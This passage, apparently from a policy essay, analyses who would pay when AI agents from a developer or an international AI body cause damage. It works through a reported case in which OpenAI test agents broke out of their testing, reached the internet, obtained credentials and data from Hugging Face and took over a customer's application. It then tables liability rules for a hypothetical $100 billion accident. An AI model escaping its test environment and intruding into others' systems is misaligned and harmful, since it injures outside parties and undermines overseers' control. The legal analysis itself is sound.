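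The known damage was fairly limited. According to an account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents obtained some private data and credentials, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents used one account on each of four other services. They also took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

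Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, rather than suing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

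Liability is uncertain even for a private developer. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the US computer crime statute requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended its AI to break into Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the statute would probably have applied if a human had done the same thing, but that the legal consequences for OpenAI are unclear.

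A claim for negligence looks more promising. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were, and the tests resumed after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and show how much the failure had cost.

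Now suppose that the developer had been an international organization. Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the owners of the four accounts could all have complaints, but their options would be different:

If Hugging Face sued in the United States and the organization had only the immunity of the 1945 Act, Hugging Face could argue that the testing was commercial because private companies also test models. The organization would reply that the complaint was essentially about a break-in, not a sale. Hugging Face could also rely on the exception for property damage in the United States, but a judge might doubt that copying data damages property, or treat the choice of safeguards as a discretionary decision, which the exception does not cover. If a treaty gave the organization full immunity, the judge would dismiss the case.

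**The organization's own claims procedure.** Under rules like CERN's, the organization would have to provide a fair way to settle claims for damage. Following *Waite and Kennedy*, a European court might consider whether it had done so. The procedure would probably be the victims' best option if it were independent.

Hugging Face's home government could bring a claim on its behalf, but it would have to identify an international obligation that the organization had broken. States must not knowingly allow their territory to be used to harm other states, but it is unsettled whether an organization has a similar duty and what that duty would require of an AI laboratory. It is also doubtful that software counts as a "person or entity" under the 2011 articles. The government would do better to rely on the conduct of the staff, who ran the tests with reduced safeguards and resumed them after the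 warnings.

The victims would have no obvious claim against the member states, unless one had promised to pay or had directed the tests itself.

Victims would also have trouble getting evidence. An American court can order a company to hand over its records, but an international organization's records are inviolable. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought. An AI development body could refuse to give similar records to a victim, who might then be unable to prove that anyone had ignored a warning. The claims tribunal should therefore have the power to examine such records in private.

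Forethought's plan to use contractors could help the victims here. A private laboratory that ran the tests would have no immunity of its own, so Hugging Face could sue it. The laboratory would probably foresee this and ask the organization to cover its losses, so the organization would end up paying.

Schneier's article also predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The reverse could happen if an organization that China had not joined lost control of agents and they broke into a Chinese company. China might not recognize the organization or its claims procedure, and might demand compensation from the United States or retaliate.

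### A $100 billion accident

Suppose agents from Forethought's organization disrupt banks and hospitals in several countries and cause $100 billion of damage. A tribunal upholds every claim, but the organization has only $20 billion in assets. Even if it sells those assets at full value and has no other debts, the victims are still owed $80 billion.

If each shareholder pays its part of the missing $80 billion under Forethought's division of the equity, the calculation is:

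- United States: 0.52 × 80 = $41.6 billion
- Other eight founders: 0.15 × 80 = $12 billion, or $1.5 billion each if they hold equal shares
- Other shareholders: 0.33 × 80 = $26.4 billion

The result depends heavily on the rule, as the following table shows in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Organization | United States | Other eight founders | Other shareholders | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
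| Members owe nothing, as in the Tin Council case | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| The United States alone has accepted responsibility to all victims, under Article 62 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each shareholder owes its share | 20 | 41.6 | 12 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Joint and several liability; claimants collect from the United States and nobody reimburses it | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint and several liability; the others then reimburse the United States by equity | 20 | 41.6 | 12 | 26.4 | 0 |
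| A nuclear-style fund with a limit of $50 billion | 20 | 22.8 | 2.25 | 4.95 | 50 |

In the nuclear-style fund, the organization pays the first $20 billion. The host state adds $15 billion, and all shareholders add another $15 billion according to their equity. In the table, the agents come from a data centre in the United States. If they came from one in the Netherlands, the Dutch government would owe the host's $15 billion instead, which might make smaller countries reluctant to offer a site.

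The "other shareholders" would be the hardest to collect from. Countries in good standing would owe $8 billion for their 10% of the equity, though many would have received their shares simply for agreeing not to train the largest models. The founders should exempt these shares, because it would be strange to charge a poor country for an accident at an organization it had no real influence over.

Buyers would hold the remaining 23% and owe $18.4 billion. Some would be companies and private investors, who might refuse to buy shares that could cost them more than they invested. They would not be parties to a treaty modelled on the space convention, so a claimant could not use it to collect from them. If the accident happened before anyone had bought these shares and the other shareholders divided the whole $80 billion, the United States would owe about $54 billion.

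Joint and several liability gives victims the best chance of full payment, but it could be ruinous for a small member. If the United States refused to pay, a claimant could demand the entire $80 billion from New Zealand, about 30% of its annual GDP. New Zealand could then ask the other members to reimburse it, but it would face the disagreements that Lord Templeman described.

Development banks use a compromise called callable capital, which is money that members promise to pay only if the bank cannot meet its obligations. The World Bank's members have paid in a small part of their capital and promised the rest, which the bank has never called on. The founders of an AI development body could promise $80 billion in this way, divided in proportion to their equity, and make it available to accident victims as well as lenders. The United States would then owe up to $41.6 billion, and New Zealand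 up to $1.5 billion, however large the damage. In a $300 billion accident, $200 billion of the victims' losses would still be uncompensated.

Victims would also need a way to enforce these promises in national courts. Each founder could pass a law that lets victims sue it for its share, and the US Congress could approve the US share in advance. Otherwise, victims would have to wait for Congress to vote after an accident that might have hurt mostly foreigners.
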